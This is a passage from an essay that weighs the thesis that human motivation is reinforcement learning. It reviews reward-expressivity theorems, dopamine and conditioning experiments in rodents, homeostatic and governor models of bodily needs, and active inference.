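The other option is to use more than one reward. Shuwa Miura shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For the editor, one reward could give −1 for British spelling in chapter one and +1 for British spelling in chapter two, while a second reward does the reverse. Ignoring discounting, a consistent book totals 0 on both, and a mixed book totals −1 on one of them. Requiring both totals to be at least zero permits exactly the consistent books.

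Adding memory to the state matters more for people, because a human editor remembers how she spelled words in the first chapter. The proof shows that, for some choices of states, a Markov reward cannot express every goal. It does not rule out a Markov reward that expresses a desire for consistency in a brain with a memory.

### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, meaning sequences of everything the agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

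- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** An agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
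- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1. The factor may depend on the step but not on the futures.

All but the last come from the theory of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Those four are already enough to make the reward hypothesis true if reward may depend on the agent's whole history, because the reward for each step can simply be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. Temporal γ-indifference is what allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone. In symbols, with u for utility and r for reward:

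u(step, then future) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(future)

This is the discounted return again, except that the discount can vary from step to step. The framework also covers average reward when γ is fixed at 1, so it still applies if we prefer averages to discounted sums, as Sennesh does.

Human preferences may break several of these conditions. Completeness is doubtful when goods are hard to compare. Suppose a student can't choose between becoming a nurse and becoming a violinist. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 a year for nurses would make her choose nursing. It probably wouldn't, which suggests that she hasn't ranked the two careers at all, even as equals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises the same difficulty about comparing happiness with justice, and a walk on the beach with breakfast.

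Some attitudes to risk break independence. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Each choice is whether to swap an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, with the outcome in the remaining 89% of cases the same either way. Independence therefore requires the same answer both times.

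Ordinary caution, by contrast, is compatible with independence. Most people would take $900,000 for certain over a coin flip for $2 million, and Skalse and Abate explain this by supposing that $2 million is less than twice as good as $900,000. But such caution can conflict with temporal γ-indifference when the appeal of a gamble depends on how much the person has already gained. Skalse and Abate proved that, with a fixed discount rate of at least 0.5, no one can rewrite a Markov reward to add this kind of caution about total reward in every environment.

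Absolute rules violate continuity. If someone would refuse any amount of money to take even a one-in-a-billion risk of betraying a friend, no odds would make them indifferent between taking the gamble and refusing it. Probably few people are like this, since parents who would never trade a child's life for a party still accept a small risk of a fatal crash when they drive their children to parties.

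Dependence on history is much more common. A man may prefer keeping $20 to giving it to Ann on most days, but prefer giving it to her if she lent him $20 last week. Under temporal γ-indifference, an earlier step can weaken or erase a preference between two futures but can never reverse it. The loan reverses the man's preference, which breaks this condition, and the editor breaks it in the same way. This failure is also the easiest to repair, because the man remembers the loan and his reward could depend on that memory.

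Skalse and Abate describe another kind of goal that is hard to express as a reward. A woman may want to be *able* to leave her country without wanting to leave it. Her wish is about which options she has, but an ordinary reward depends on what happens. A designer who knew her environment in detail could reward every state from which she can leave, but no single ordinary reward function would work in all environments. The hunger striker's wish for freedom seems to be of this kind. On Byrnes's account, reward can depend on what a person is thinking, so he could reply that a prisoner's reward can depend on thoughts about the locked door.

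Bowling and colleagues also reply to the objection that people are irrational. They argue that a person could have perfectly orderly goals and still pursue them badly. This reply works well for a designer, who can reconsider what she wants from a robot until her preferences are in order. It helps less with a theory of human motivation, which has to explain the preferences people actually have.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan count the reward hypothesis among three "dogmas" of reinforcement learning, but they don't ask researchers to abandon it. They grant that Sutton offered it as a hypothesis and that it led to many of the field's best results. They advise researchers to remember that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five conditions, and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, such as constraints and logical rules. This seems right, because the hypothesis is true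 of orderly goals but false of some others, and nobody has shown that all human goals are orderly.

### Fitted rewards and training rewards

These results all concern whether a reward function matches a goal or a pattern of behaviour. They don't show whether any reward produced that goal or behaviour. Abel and colleagues list ignoring reward's role in learning as one of their assumptions.

An observer can fit a reward function to behaviour after the fact. Researchers in *inverse RL* start from what someone does and look for a reward function that would make it optimal, and they usually find that many would. Sutton seems to accept that whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer. According to Matuschak's notes in *Rich Sutton*, he argued in a 2016 essay, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand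 its behaviour. This definition might apply even to a thermostat.

A training reward is a physical signal that changes the agent that receives it. AlphaZero's +1 and −1, for example, are numbers in a computer's memory that programmers can change. If people have a training reward, it is something in their bodies that researchers could in principle find, block or reverse.

A reward function that fits behaviour and a reward signal that trains the brain can each exist without the other. An observer could fit a reward function to a spider's web-building even if the spider builds purely by instinct. A training signal could also shape a woman whose preferences fit no Markov reward because she makes Allais's pair of choices and can't rank nursing against music. Her learning might be incomplete, or her experience might never have taught her how to weigh one part of life against another. The theorems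 about which goals a reward can express therefore don't refute Byrnes, and the ease of fitting a reward to behaviour doesn't support him.

The claim that human motivation is RL, even in the broad sense, is testable only if it is about training rewards. The insect leg experiment is a small example of such a test. An observer could fit a reward function equally well to the movements of the master leg or the yoked one. The experimenter could show that the master leg had learned from the shocks only by controlling what caused them. A comparable test for compassion would identify the signal that supposedly trains it, then check whether people in whom that signal is missing or altered grow up to care about different things.

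## What brain and conditioning experiments show

The best candidate for a physical training signal is dopamine. Cells in the midbrain release this chemical into the striatum, a deep brain region that helps select actions. Researchers can measure its release within a fraction of a second. They can also switch the cells on or off with light (optogenetics) and see how that changes what an animal learns. Nearly all the experiments below used rats or mice, so they apply to human motives only to the extent that our brains work the same way.

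### Dopamine as a prediction error

In a typical experiment, a tone sounds and an animal gets a drop of sweet liquid a few seconds later. At first, its dopamine cells respond to the liquid. Once the animal has learned that the tone predicts the liquid, they respond to the tone instead. Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued in 1997 that this pattern matches the prediction error of temporal-difference learning, and *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* draws the same parallel.

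Suppose the liquid is worth 1 and there is no discounting. Before learning, the animal expects nothing, so the error when the liquid arrives is 1 − 0 = 1. After learning, the tone has a value of 1, so the error when the liquid arrives is 1 − 1 = 0. The tone is still unexpected and raises the animal's estimate from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 now occurs at the tone. If the liquid then doesn't arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1, and dopamine should dip below its normal level.

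Dopamine also has the physical effect that a training signal would need to have. According to *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice*, it changes the strength of the connections from the cortex to the striatum, and both recordings and optogenetic experiments support the idea that it acts as a teaching signal.

The dopamine findings are the best evidence that brains do something close to RL in the narrow sense, because they match a particular equation that could easily have been wrong. For example, dopamine cells might never have stopped responding to the liquid. The broad sense would have been much harder to contradict, since any signal that follows good outcomes and changes later behaviour would have fit it. The findings also don't show where the reward in the equation comes from, which is the part of Byrnes's thesis that his critics most dispute.

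### Learning backwards from a reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that dopamine only sometimes resembles a prediction error. They propose that when something important happens, such as a reward, an animal learns by checking its memory for what came before.

The two directions of learning can give very different probabilities. Suppose a bell rings before every meal, but only one ring in ten leads to a meal. An animal that learns forwards finds that a meal follows 10% of bells, while one that learns backwards finds that a bell came before 100% of meals. The second animal stores only the backward link, but it can still work out the forward prediction using Bayes' rule and the overall rates of bells and meals.

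Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests on which the two theories disagree. In one, mice that had never done a laboratory task got drops of sugar solution at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the first drops should produce the largest dopamine response, because they are the most surprising. Instead, the response grew with experience in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't have to learn that sugar was good.

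In another test, mice learned that sugar came three seconds after a tone, and then the researchers lengthened the delay to nine seconds. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each second of delay, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.73 three seconds ahead and 0.39 nine seconds ahead, so the dopamine response to the tone should have shrunk. The mice soon learned the new timing, but the response hardly changed.

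The same laboratory, run by Vijay Namboodiri in San Francisco, has since challenged a more basic assumption of standard algorithms, that each experience adds a little learning. If that were so, mice should learn more from 50 pairings of a tone with sugar than from six. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained some mice with one minute between pairings and others with ten. The one-minute group needed 94 pairings on average before they began to lick at the tone, and the ten-minute group needed only 8.8. Both groups took about the same total training time, so nine out of ten of the one-minute group's pairings added no learning. The same pattern held for mice that learned to fear a shock.

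A programmer could reproduce this result by making the learning rate proportional to the time since the last reward, but temporal-difference learning gives no reason to do so. Burke and colleagues' backward-learning model produces the rule without adjustment.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) tested what makes mice forget a link between a tone and a reward. Mice first learned that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without sugar, until they stopped responding to it. When sugar returned, they relearned the tone within a few trials, so the old memory must have survived. A second group also heard tone A without sugar, but between those trials tone B still brought sugar. These mice relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. This makes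 sense if a mouse updates its memory only when it gets a reward, because each reward that came without tone A would then weaken the link. When the researchers used light to suppress dopamine at those rewards, the memory of tone A survived.

Defenders of prediction errors can reply that a mouse infers a change of hidden context and stores separate predictions for each context. Jeong and colleagues found that one model of this kind fitted the first two groups. They therefore gave a third group tone A alone for five days before giving them sugar with tone B. Under this model, the mice should by then have stored the old memory in a separate context, where it would be protected, but they still lost it.

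These results seriously challenge the view that dopamine carries a temporal-difference error, and so the best evidence of narrow RL in the brain. They come mostly from one laboratory, although *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* also criticises models that learn trial by trial. The results barely weaken the case for RL in the broad sense. Jeong and colleagues' theory assumes that innately meaningful events, such as the taste of sugar, trigger learning, and Byrnes could call those events primary rewards without changing position.

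These experiments hardly test the broad sense, because the sugar arrived whether or not the mouse licked at the tone. Psychologists call this *Pavlovian* conditioning. In *instrumental* conditioning, the animal has to do something to get the result, as when a rat presses a lever for food. Only instrumental conditioning clearly follows the law of effect.

### Teaching signals that carry no value

Dopamine also seems to help animals learn facts that are neither good nor bad. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats that were learning to predict neutral cues, before any of the cues were paired with reward. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting the cues and, later, errors in predicting reward. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*,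 Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented the reward before the cue. Animals normally learn something about such a cue, but they did not when the researchers inhibited their dopamine cells at the transition from reward to cue. Seitz and colleagues concluded that dopamine is a general teaching signal rather than a measure of value.

If so, a burst of dopamine isn't enough to show that something was rewarding. It might only mean that the brain was correcting its picture of the world. This makes it harder to find a reward signal behind compassion or any other motive.

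*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a dopamine signal that trains actions regardless of their results. Mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones, and had to choose the left or right port for a reward. In the lower front part of the striatum, dopamine rose with reward and dipped without it, as the standard theory predicts. In the rear part, called the tail, dopamine rose when the mouse turned towards one side, and reward made almost no difference.

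Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the signal in the tail of the striatum as an *action prediction error*, the gap between what the animal did and how strongly it expected to do it. If a mouse goes left when its brain had predicted that action with probability 0.6, the error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. After long practice, the probability might be 0.95 and the error 0.05. The recordings fit this interpretation well. The signal shrank as the mice learned and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, but a larger or smaller reward than usual did not significantly change it.

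To test whether mice learn from the signal, the researchers used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choice after certain sounds. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the same choice after those sounds. But they neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the same stimulation, so the stimulation doesn't seem to have felt good or bad to them.

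The broad sense failed this test as a complete account of how animals learn to act, because an action can become more likely just because the animal has done it before, without any good or bad result. But this kind of learning can't get far alone. In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, an agent that learned only this way kept choosing left and right at random. An agent that also learned from reward found the correct choices, and the action signal then helped make those choices stable. In mice, switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but had a consistent effect once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

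This counts against Byrnes only if a habit is a motive. Suppose a woman drives to work by her usual route for years after a faster road opens. She probably chose the route at first because it was rewarding, but repetition alone may keep her on it. If her habit is a kind of motivation, not all motivation is RL, even in the broad sense. If motives are only the things people want, the habit is irrelevant, since she doesn't particularly want to take that route.

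Byrnes never claimed that all learning in the brain is RL. In an essay that shares its title with Glukhov's *Reward is not enough*, he writes that low-level vision and hearing seem to learn purely by prediction, and that different parts of the brain get different training signals. In a young songbird, for example, one part of the brain needs to be rewarded for good singing, while the part that decides whether to practise should get more reward for practising when the singing is bad. Byrnes anticipates the reply that such a mixture is still RL, just a more sophisticated form. The term can be used that broadly, but then no finding like Greenstreet's could count against the claim that all learning in the brain is RL.

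### Rats that suddenly want salt

Some neuroscientists doubt that dopamine is mainly for learning. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that it makes rewards and their cues attractive in the moment, which they call *incentive salience* or "wanting". Berridge and a different Robinson tested how far "wanting" can depart from past experience in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013).

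Twelve rats each had a small tube leading into the mouth. Every so often, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, followed by a squirt of salt water through the tube. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats found it disgusting. A second lever, with its own sound, was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The squirts came whatever the rats did. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

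After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of a severe sodium shortage, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day, the salt lever came out without any salt water. The rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it the first time it appeared that day. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever.

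The rats didn't taste the salt water again until later that day, when their faces and tongues showed signs of pleasure. Within days, their sodium levels returned to normal and the lever lost much of its appeal, although they hadn't tasted the strong salt water in the meantime.

Simple model-free learning can't explain this result. A model-free learner stores one number for the lever, built up from past outcomes. Suppose the number is −4 at the end of training. Only further experience of the lever can change it, and the rats had none between training and the test. Even if they had seen the lever many times without salt, the number would only have moved towards 0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no reward, −4 would become −3.6, then −3.24, and so on. It would never become positive, so the rats should never have wanted to nibble the lever.

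The rats had never encountered the lever while short of sodium. A defender might call this a new situation with its own value, but that value should then start at 0 or be borrowed from the most similar situation the rats knew, which was horrible.

A model-based learner can predict which outcome is coming as well as how good it will be. The rats evidently remembered that the lever predicted salt, since a general change in mood would have affected their response to the other levers too. But *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) points out that this memory isn't enough to explain their behavior. A model-based learner normally relies on memory to value an expected outcome, and these rats had only unpleasant memories of strong salt. Their brains must therefore have had some way to work out the value of salt in the body's current state without having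 tasted it in that state.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes suggests how this could happen. In his model, a Thought Assessor learns during training to predict the taste of salt when the lever appears. It makes the same prediction on test day, but the hypothalamus and brainstem respond differently because they have an innate rule that a strong expectation of salt is good when the body lacks sodium. They therefore issue a reward for the expectation alone. On this view, the injections changed one input to an existing reward function.

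This explanation preserves the broad sense, but it requires a reward function that depends on the state of the body and the animal's own predictions, rather than a fixed score for outside events. Such a function fits the textbook framework but not the simple picture in which good experiences with a thing make us want it. Byrnes also mentions that the rats may instead have been slightly short of salt at some point, eaten slightly salty food, and generalised from that. He thinks this is less likely, but worth checking.

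Dopamine responses also change with the body's needs before the animal has had time to learn. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, let rats eat until they were full. The dopamine response to a cue for food fell quickly, though the cue had not been paired with the food again. *Reward Bases* discusses an experiment in which the response was already lower on the first trial after a reward had lost its value. A prediction error computed from stored values alone could not have changed so soon.

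Yet salt appetite may not need dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the lower striatum where researchers usually look for it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors there had no effect on animals' appetite for salt, though it did affect how much water they drank. So even if dopamine there trains behaviour, it cannot be the only way a need becomes a motive.

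### Needs that animals have to learn about

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that rats often fail to take their own needs into account. In an experiment that Byrnes describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Later, the researchers made them thirsty and disconnected the lever and chain. Sugar water was the better choice for a thirsty rat, but these rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before they ever saw the lever pressed it much more than they pulled the chain.

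Dickinson and Balleine call this *incentive learning*. A rat has to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is especially good in that state. This supports the broad sense, because experiencing a good result changed what the rats later worked for. The broad sense would have failed this test if drinking while thirsty had made no difference.

The experiment also rules out two simpler ideas. The rats can't have been planners with full access to their own reward function, or they would have known what to do without having had the drink. The second group can't have been purely model-free either, because they had pressed the lever only when hungry. To favour it when thirsty, they had to combine a memory of what the lever brings with a memory of how good that is to a thirsty rat.

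The salt rats may have needed no such lesson because they only had to react to a lever, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to choose an action. Robinson and Berridge note that rats in earlier studies also failed to work for salt when they first became short of it, so the use of salt rather than sugar doesn't fully explain the difference.

Byrnes thinks the delay before the outcome matters most. The salt squirt came the instant the lever withdrew, while a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk over and open a flap. He proposes that the brain's general estimate of value reaches far into the future, while its predictions of particular bodily events, such as tasting salt or feeling sick, reach only seconds ahead. The innate circuits can adjust only in response to those short-range predictions.

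Balleine found good evidence for this in 1992, partly by accident. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but then mostly didn't open the flap to get the food. Their lever pressing still reflected the food's value when they were hungry, even though their use of the flap had adjusted to their being full. The smell of food might have explained this difference, but a more careful experiment in 1995 also found that incentive learning mattered more for distant results than for immediate ones.

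Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and threw up. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. He had developed an aversion to watermelon overnight, but it hadn't affected his decision to buy some. In *Re SMTM*, Byrnes cites the story as evidence that bodily needs guide deliberate action through reward rather than controlling it directly.

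An animal's need can easily be mistaken for its reason for acting, as a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues shows. For one group of rats, pressing a lever opened a door to salt water, while a door to plain water opened by itself. For a second group, the doors were swapped. When the researchers made the rats short of sodium and sealed the doors, both groups pressed the lever equally often, even though it had never brought the second group any salt. The need still mattered, because rats that had tasted more salt water in training pressed more. Byrnes suggests that being in the cage made the rats expect salt, which made them generally eager, and that they pressed the lever because it was the obvious thing to press.

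After long practice, rats can also keep pressing a lever even when they no longer want what it brings. The standard explanation is that pressing the lever still has a stored model-free value. Another possibility, based on Greenstreet and colleagues' action signal, is that the rat repeats the action because it has always done so. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the rat may still be predicting an outcome, but that the prediction has become less specific over time, changing from "watermelon" to something like "tasty food". Only the action-signal explanation falls outside the broad sense of RL, and we can't tell from the lever-pressing alone which explanation is right.

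Byrnes's account fits both the salt rats and the thirsty rats, but it would also have fitted the opposite results. If the salt rats had kept avoiding the lever, he could have said their prediction of salt was too weak to reach the innate circuits. If the thirsty rats had pressed for sugar water at once, he could have said their prediction was strong enough. Very dilute sugar water did produce an immediate change, which Dickinson and Balleine explained by its tasting like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. Byrnes admits that such experiments are hard to interpret, and doesn't consider them among the better ways to learn about the brain.

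But Byrnes's view makes predictions that could fail. It predicts that the rats' sudden attraction to the lever would weaken or disappear if the salt squirt came 30 seconds after the lever withdrew. It also predicts that such immediate changes occur only for needs that evolution has prepared the animal for. Suppose researchers gave rats a new drug that caused an illness only one artificial compound could relieve, and the rats had only ever known that compound as a nasty taste. If they ran to the compound's cue the first time they felt ill, neither past reward nor an innate drive could explain it, and this would be strong evidence against his thesis.

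## Bodily needs as control systems

The salt rats behaved a little like a house with a thermostat. They went for the salt lever when short of sodium and lost much of their interest once their levels recovered. In the main rival to Byrnes's thesis, which starts from this similarity, every motive is a *feedback controller*. It measures some variable, compares it with a target called the *set point*, and acts to shrink the difference, or *error*. A thermostat does this without learning, so if motives are only controllers, human motivation isn't RL even in the broad sense.

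### Governors that vote

In *The Mind in the Wheel*, the bloggers SlimeMoldTimeMold (2025) defend a sweeping version of this view. They call each controller a *governor* and suppose that people have separate governors for thirst, pain, getting too cold, getting too hot, and so on.

A person has many governors but one body, so something has to choose between them. In the bloggers' metaphor, the governors vote on what to do. A governor with a bigger error gets more votes, and the action with the most votes wins if its lead is large enough. Very small numbers of votes are ignored, which is why a slightly hungry man stays on the couch. When someone wakes at night needing to pee, the bladder and hygiene governors vote for the toilet, while the warmth and sleep governors vote for the bed. Neither side wins until the bladder governor's error is big enough.

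SlimeMoldTimeMold also argue that the brain contains no reward and no value. They imagine a mouse in a cage that is too hot, with a red lever that heats the cage and a blue lever that cools it. The mouse tries red, gets hotter, and gives red a value of −1. It tries blue, gets cooler, and gives blue +1. It keeps pressing blue until the cage is too cold, and the value of blue sinks to 0. Now the mouse is freezing but presses neither lever, because red still has the value of −1 it got when the cage was too hot.

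This defeats one kind of RL, a model-free learner with no information about its own temperature. The bloggers consider letting the mouse store separate values for each situation, but object that it would need values for thousands of situations and couldn't apply what it learned in one to another. A model-based learner avoids this problem. It learns once that blue cools the cage, which is much the same thing the bloggers' own mouse learns, and then works out whether cooler would be better right now.

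They then reintroduce RL by proposing that every governor runs an algorithm like Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of each action in each state. Each governor would track how actions change its own error. Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist, had already designed a similar system, in which several agents learn from separate reward functions and compete for control, with no overall reward.

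So the theory has no single reward, but it is still RL in the broad sense, since actions become more likely after good results and less likely after bad ones. The bloggers' disagreement with Byrnes is about the stage at which the brain combines its needs. Byrnes thinks it combines them into one signal that drives learning, while the bloggers think it learns about each need separately and combines them only when it chooses an action.

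### What RL leaves to reflexes and attention

In *Re SMTM*, Byrnes accepts that the brain contains controllers but rejects the voting. He proposes that controllers contribute to a reward signal, and that the reward signal then trains voluntary action. In the case of a full bladder, stretch receptors send signals to a controller, which has four kinds of output:

- a reflex, such as relaxing the bladder wall
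- a conscious feeling of needing to pee
- a motivational signal that makes the feeling unpleasant and relief pleasant
- a signal that forces attention onto the feeling, so that it is hard to think about anything else

Only the motivational signal works through reward. It is how a person learns to look for a bathroom, and her search, unlike the reflex, uses everything she knows about buildings and signs.

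Forced attention can work against reward. Thinking about a disaster is unpleasant, so reward should teach an anxious man to stop, but on Byrnes's account an involuntary signal keeps bringing the thought back. His worry affects what he does all day, though reward doesn't sustain it. If worry counts as motivation, then even on the account of Byrnes, the thesis's strongest defender, the claim that all motivation is RL can only hold for voluntary motivation.

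Byrnes defines "voluntary" as controlled by RL, which would make the thesis true whatever the brain is like. A better test would be whether people can do the thing for an arbitrary payment. Most people would raise an arm for $100, but few could raise goosebumps, however much they wanted the money. Someone could get goosebumps by stepping into a cold shower, but then the stepping is the voluntary part. This test assumes nothing about where the desire for money came from, so Byrnes could still turn out to be wrong about that.

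### The toilet and the tenth donut

Byrnes objects to the governor theory by pointing out that he sometimes doesn't drink so that he won't have to pee later, even though his bladder's error is zero at that moment and its governor should be inactive. He adds that he may have misunderstood the theory.

SlimeMoldTimeMold had dealt with this three months earlier. They wrote that governors are predictive, so the pain governor can vote against touching a hot stove while nothing hurts. They suggest that votes may depend on how much an action would change the error, rather than on the current error. A woman about to board a coach with no toilet could therefore turn down a coffee because her bladder governor predicts a large error two hours later.

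But that governor now needs a model of the world that covers coffee, coaches and kidneys. Either every governor has its own model, which would be hugely wasteful, or they all share one. With a shared model, one part of the brain predicts what will happen and a set of innate circuits responds to the predictions. This is close to Byrnes's picture. It would also answer his complaint that people know many things, such as how to spell, that belong to no particular governor.

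Dickinson's watermelon is harder to explain with governors, because he set out to buy it and felt sick only when he saw it. A nausea governor that could look far ahead should have voted against the walk. If it could look only seconds ahead, the bloggers would need to explain separately how the bladder governor can refuse a coffee. They could say that governors differ in how far ahead they look. Byrnes's account covers both cases without this addition, because the woman has learned from past journeys that a full bladder on a coach is bad, while Dickinson had not eaten watermelon again after it made him sick.

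The bloggers argue that nothing is always rewarding, because the first donut after a long day is rewarding but the tenth is punishing. Byrnes replies that reward is a signal in the brain, and the example only shows that it isn't a property of donuts. Eating while hungry and eating while full are different events, just as chocolate donuts and mud donuts are different foods.

He is right, since even a textbook reward function can depend on the agent's state. But the same reply could explain any pattern of eating, so it yields no predictions until someone specifies the reward function.

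### Reward as movement towards a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, did this. They represent the body's state as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as glucose or temperature. The *drive* measures how far that point is from the set point, and reward is the reduction in drive:

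reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the set point for energy is 100, the drive is the squared distance from it, and a donut adds ten units.

| Energy before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40² = 1,600 | 30² = 900 | 700 |
| 95 | 5² = 25 | 5² = 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0² = 0 | 10² = 100 | −100 |

The reward for eating the donut falls from large to negative as the eater's starting level rises, even though the donut and the reward function stay the same. An eater who starts at 95 goes from five units too low to five units too high, so the reward is zero.

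In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, one unmet need can also make satisfying another less rewarding. One version adds the fourth powers of the distances and takes the square root, which gives the same numbers as before when only one need is unmet. If the hungry eater at 60 is also 40 units short of water, eating the donut lowers her total drive from about 2,263 to 1,836. Her thirst therefore reduces the donut's reward from 700 to about 427.

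They proved that seeking this reward and keeping the body stable are the same task, provided the agent discounts the future. If γ is the discount rate, then:

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The starting drive is fixed, so the only way to get more reward is to have less drive along the way. Suppose someone at 60 can eat a meal that adds 40 units, either now or one step later. Eating now gives a reward of 1,600. With γ = 0.9, waiting gives 0.9 × 1,600 = 1,440. Without discounting, both give 1,600. Nearly starving before eating back to the setpoint also gives 1,600, because the extra reward for recovering cancels the punishment for getting hungrier.

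This is awkward for Sennesh, who objects to discounting and prefers long-run averages. As long as an animal stays alive, its average reduction in drive over a long life is about zero whatever it does, because increases and decreases in drive cancel out. Anyone who uses averages would therefore have to reward low drive instead of reductions in drive.

The theory also needs to explain why some things that meet a need aren't rewarding. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected it and introduced a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and the animals soon learned to peck it. For the other, it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach, and the animals never learned to peck it. But water in the stomach did help determine when the animals stopped. When the experimenter split the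 water between the mouth and the stomach, they stopped after the same total amount, whatever the split.

Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a drink will help, and bases reward on this estimate. This also explains why animals like saccharin, which has no calories. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with governors that learn from actual changes in their error, because water in the stomach does relieve thirst. Defenders of the governors could reply that the relief is delayed. They could also distinguish the signal that teaches from the signal that stops the drinking, as Byrnes does.

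Homeostatic RL has difficulty explaining how thirsty rats learn to choose sugar water. An agent that could plan with Keramati and Gutkin's reward function, and knew what sugar water does for the body, should choose it as soon as it became thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine's rats did so only after they had previously drunk it while thirsty. The slides *interface problem experience* quote the psychologists' conclusion that this kind of learning frees goal-directed actions "from the tyranny of primary motivation". If they are right, planning can't always use the reward function directly.

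People also eat past the set point. SlimeMoldTimeMold describe a study in which 14 men ate about 1,500 calories of pizza when asked to stop at "comfortably full", and over 3,000 when asked to eat until they couldn't manage another bite. The bloggers suggest that hunger and satiety are separate governors with a gap between their set points, and that the men kept eating in that gap because they wanted to please the researchers.

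Keramati and Gutkin model delicious food by adding a bonus that doesn't depend on need. With a bonus of 300 per donut, a donut eaten at the set point of 100 earns −100 + 300 = 200, so the agent keeps eating. They show that this is equivalent to moving the set point to 115, or to an agent that underestimates its energy level by 15 units. Because all three explanations predict the same eating, a researcher would have to tell them apart by measuring something else the controller affects, such as how much heat the body produces.

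Another experiment produced a response that is hard to classify as voluntary or involuntary. Researchers gave animals alcohol every day after a distinctive signal. On the first day the animals' temperature dropped sharply, but over eight days the drop disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin model the warming as an action that the agent learns because it keeps temperature near the set point. In Byrnes's scheme, it looks more like a reflex with a learned trigger. An experimenter could compare the two explanations by giving animals sugar whenever they warmed up. If they learned to warm up for sugar, reward would control the response. If they didn't, learned prediction would be the better explanation.

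### Active inference and allostasis

A third account, *active inference*, does without reward. An agent predicts what it will sense, and when a prediction fails, it can either revise the prediction or act to make it come true. A thirsty person expects to be well hydrated, so she drinks. The agent aims to avoid *surprise*, which is high when its sensations are improbable under its model. Agents can't calculate surprise directly, so they reduce *free energy*, which they can calculate and which is never lower than surprise.

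In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) tested this on a standard RL problem. A car has to park near the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The researchers chose the parking place and calculated a set of forces that would carry a car there from anywhere. Over 16 trials, the agent rode passively in this environment and learned to expect that motion. The researchers then removed the forces and let the agent act. It backed up, gained momentum and parked, because it expected to move that way.

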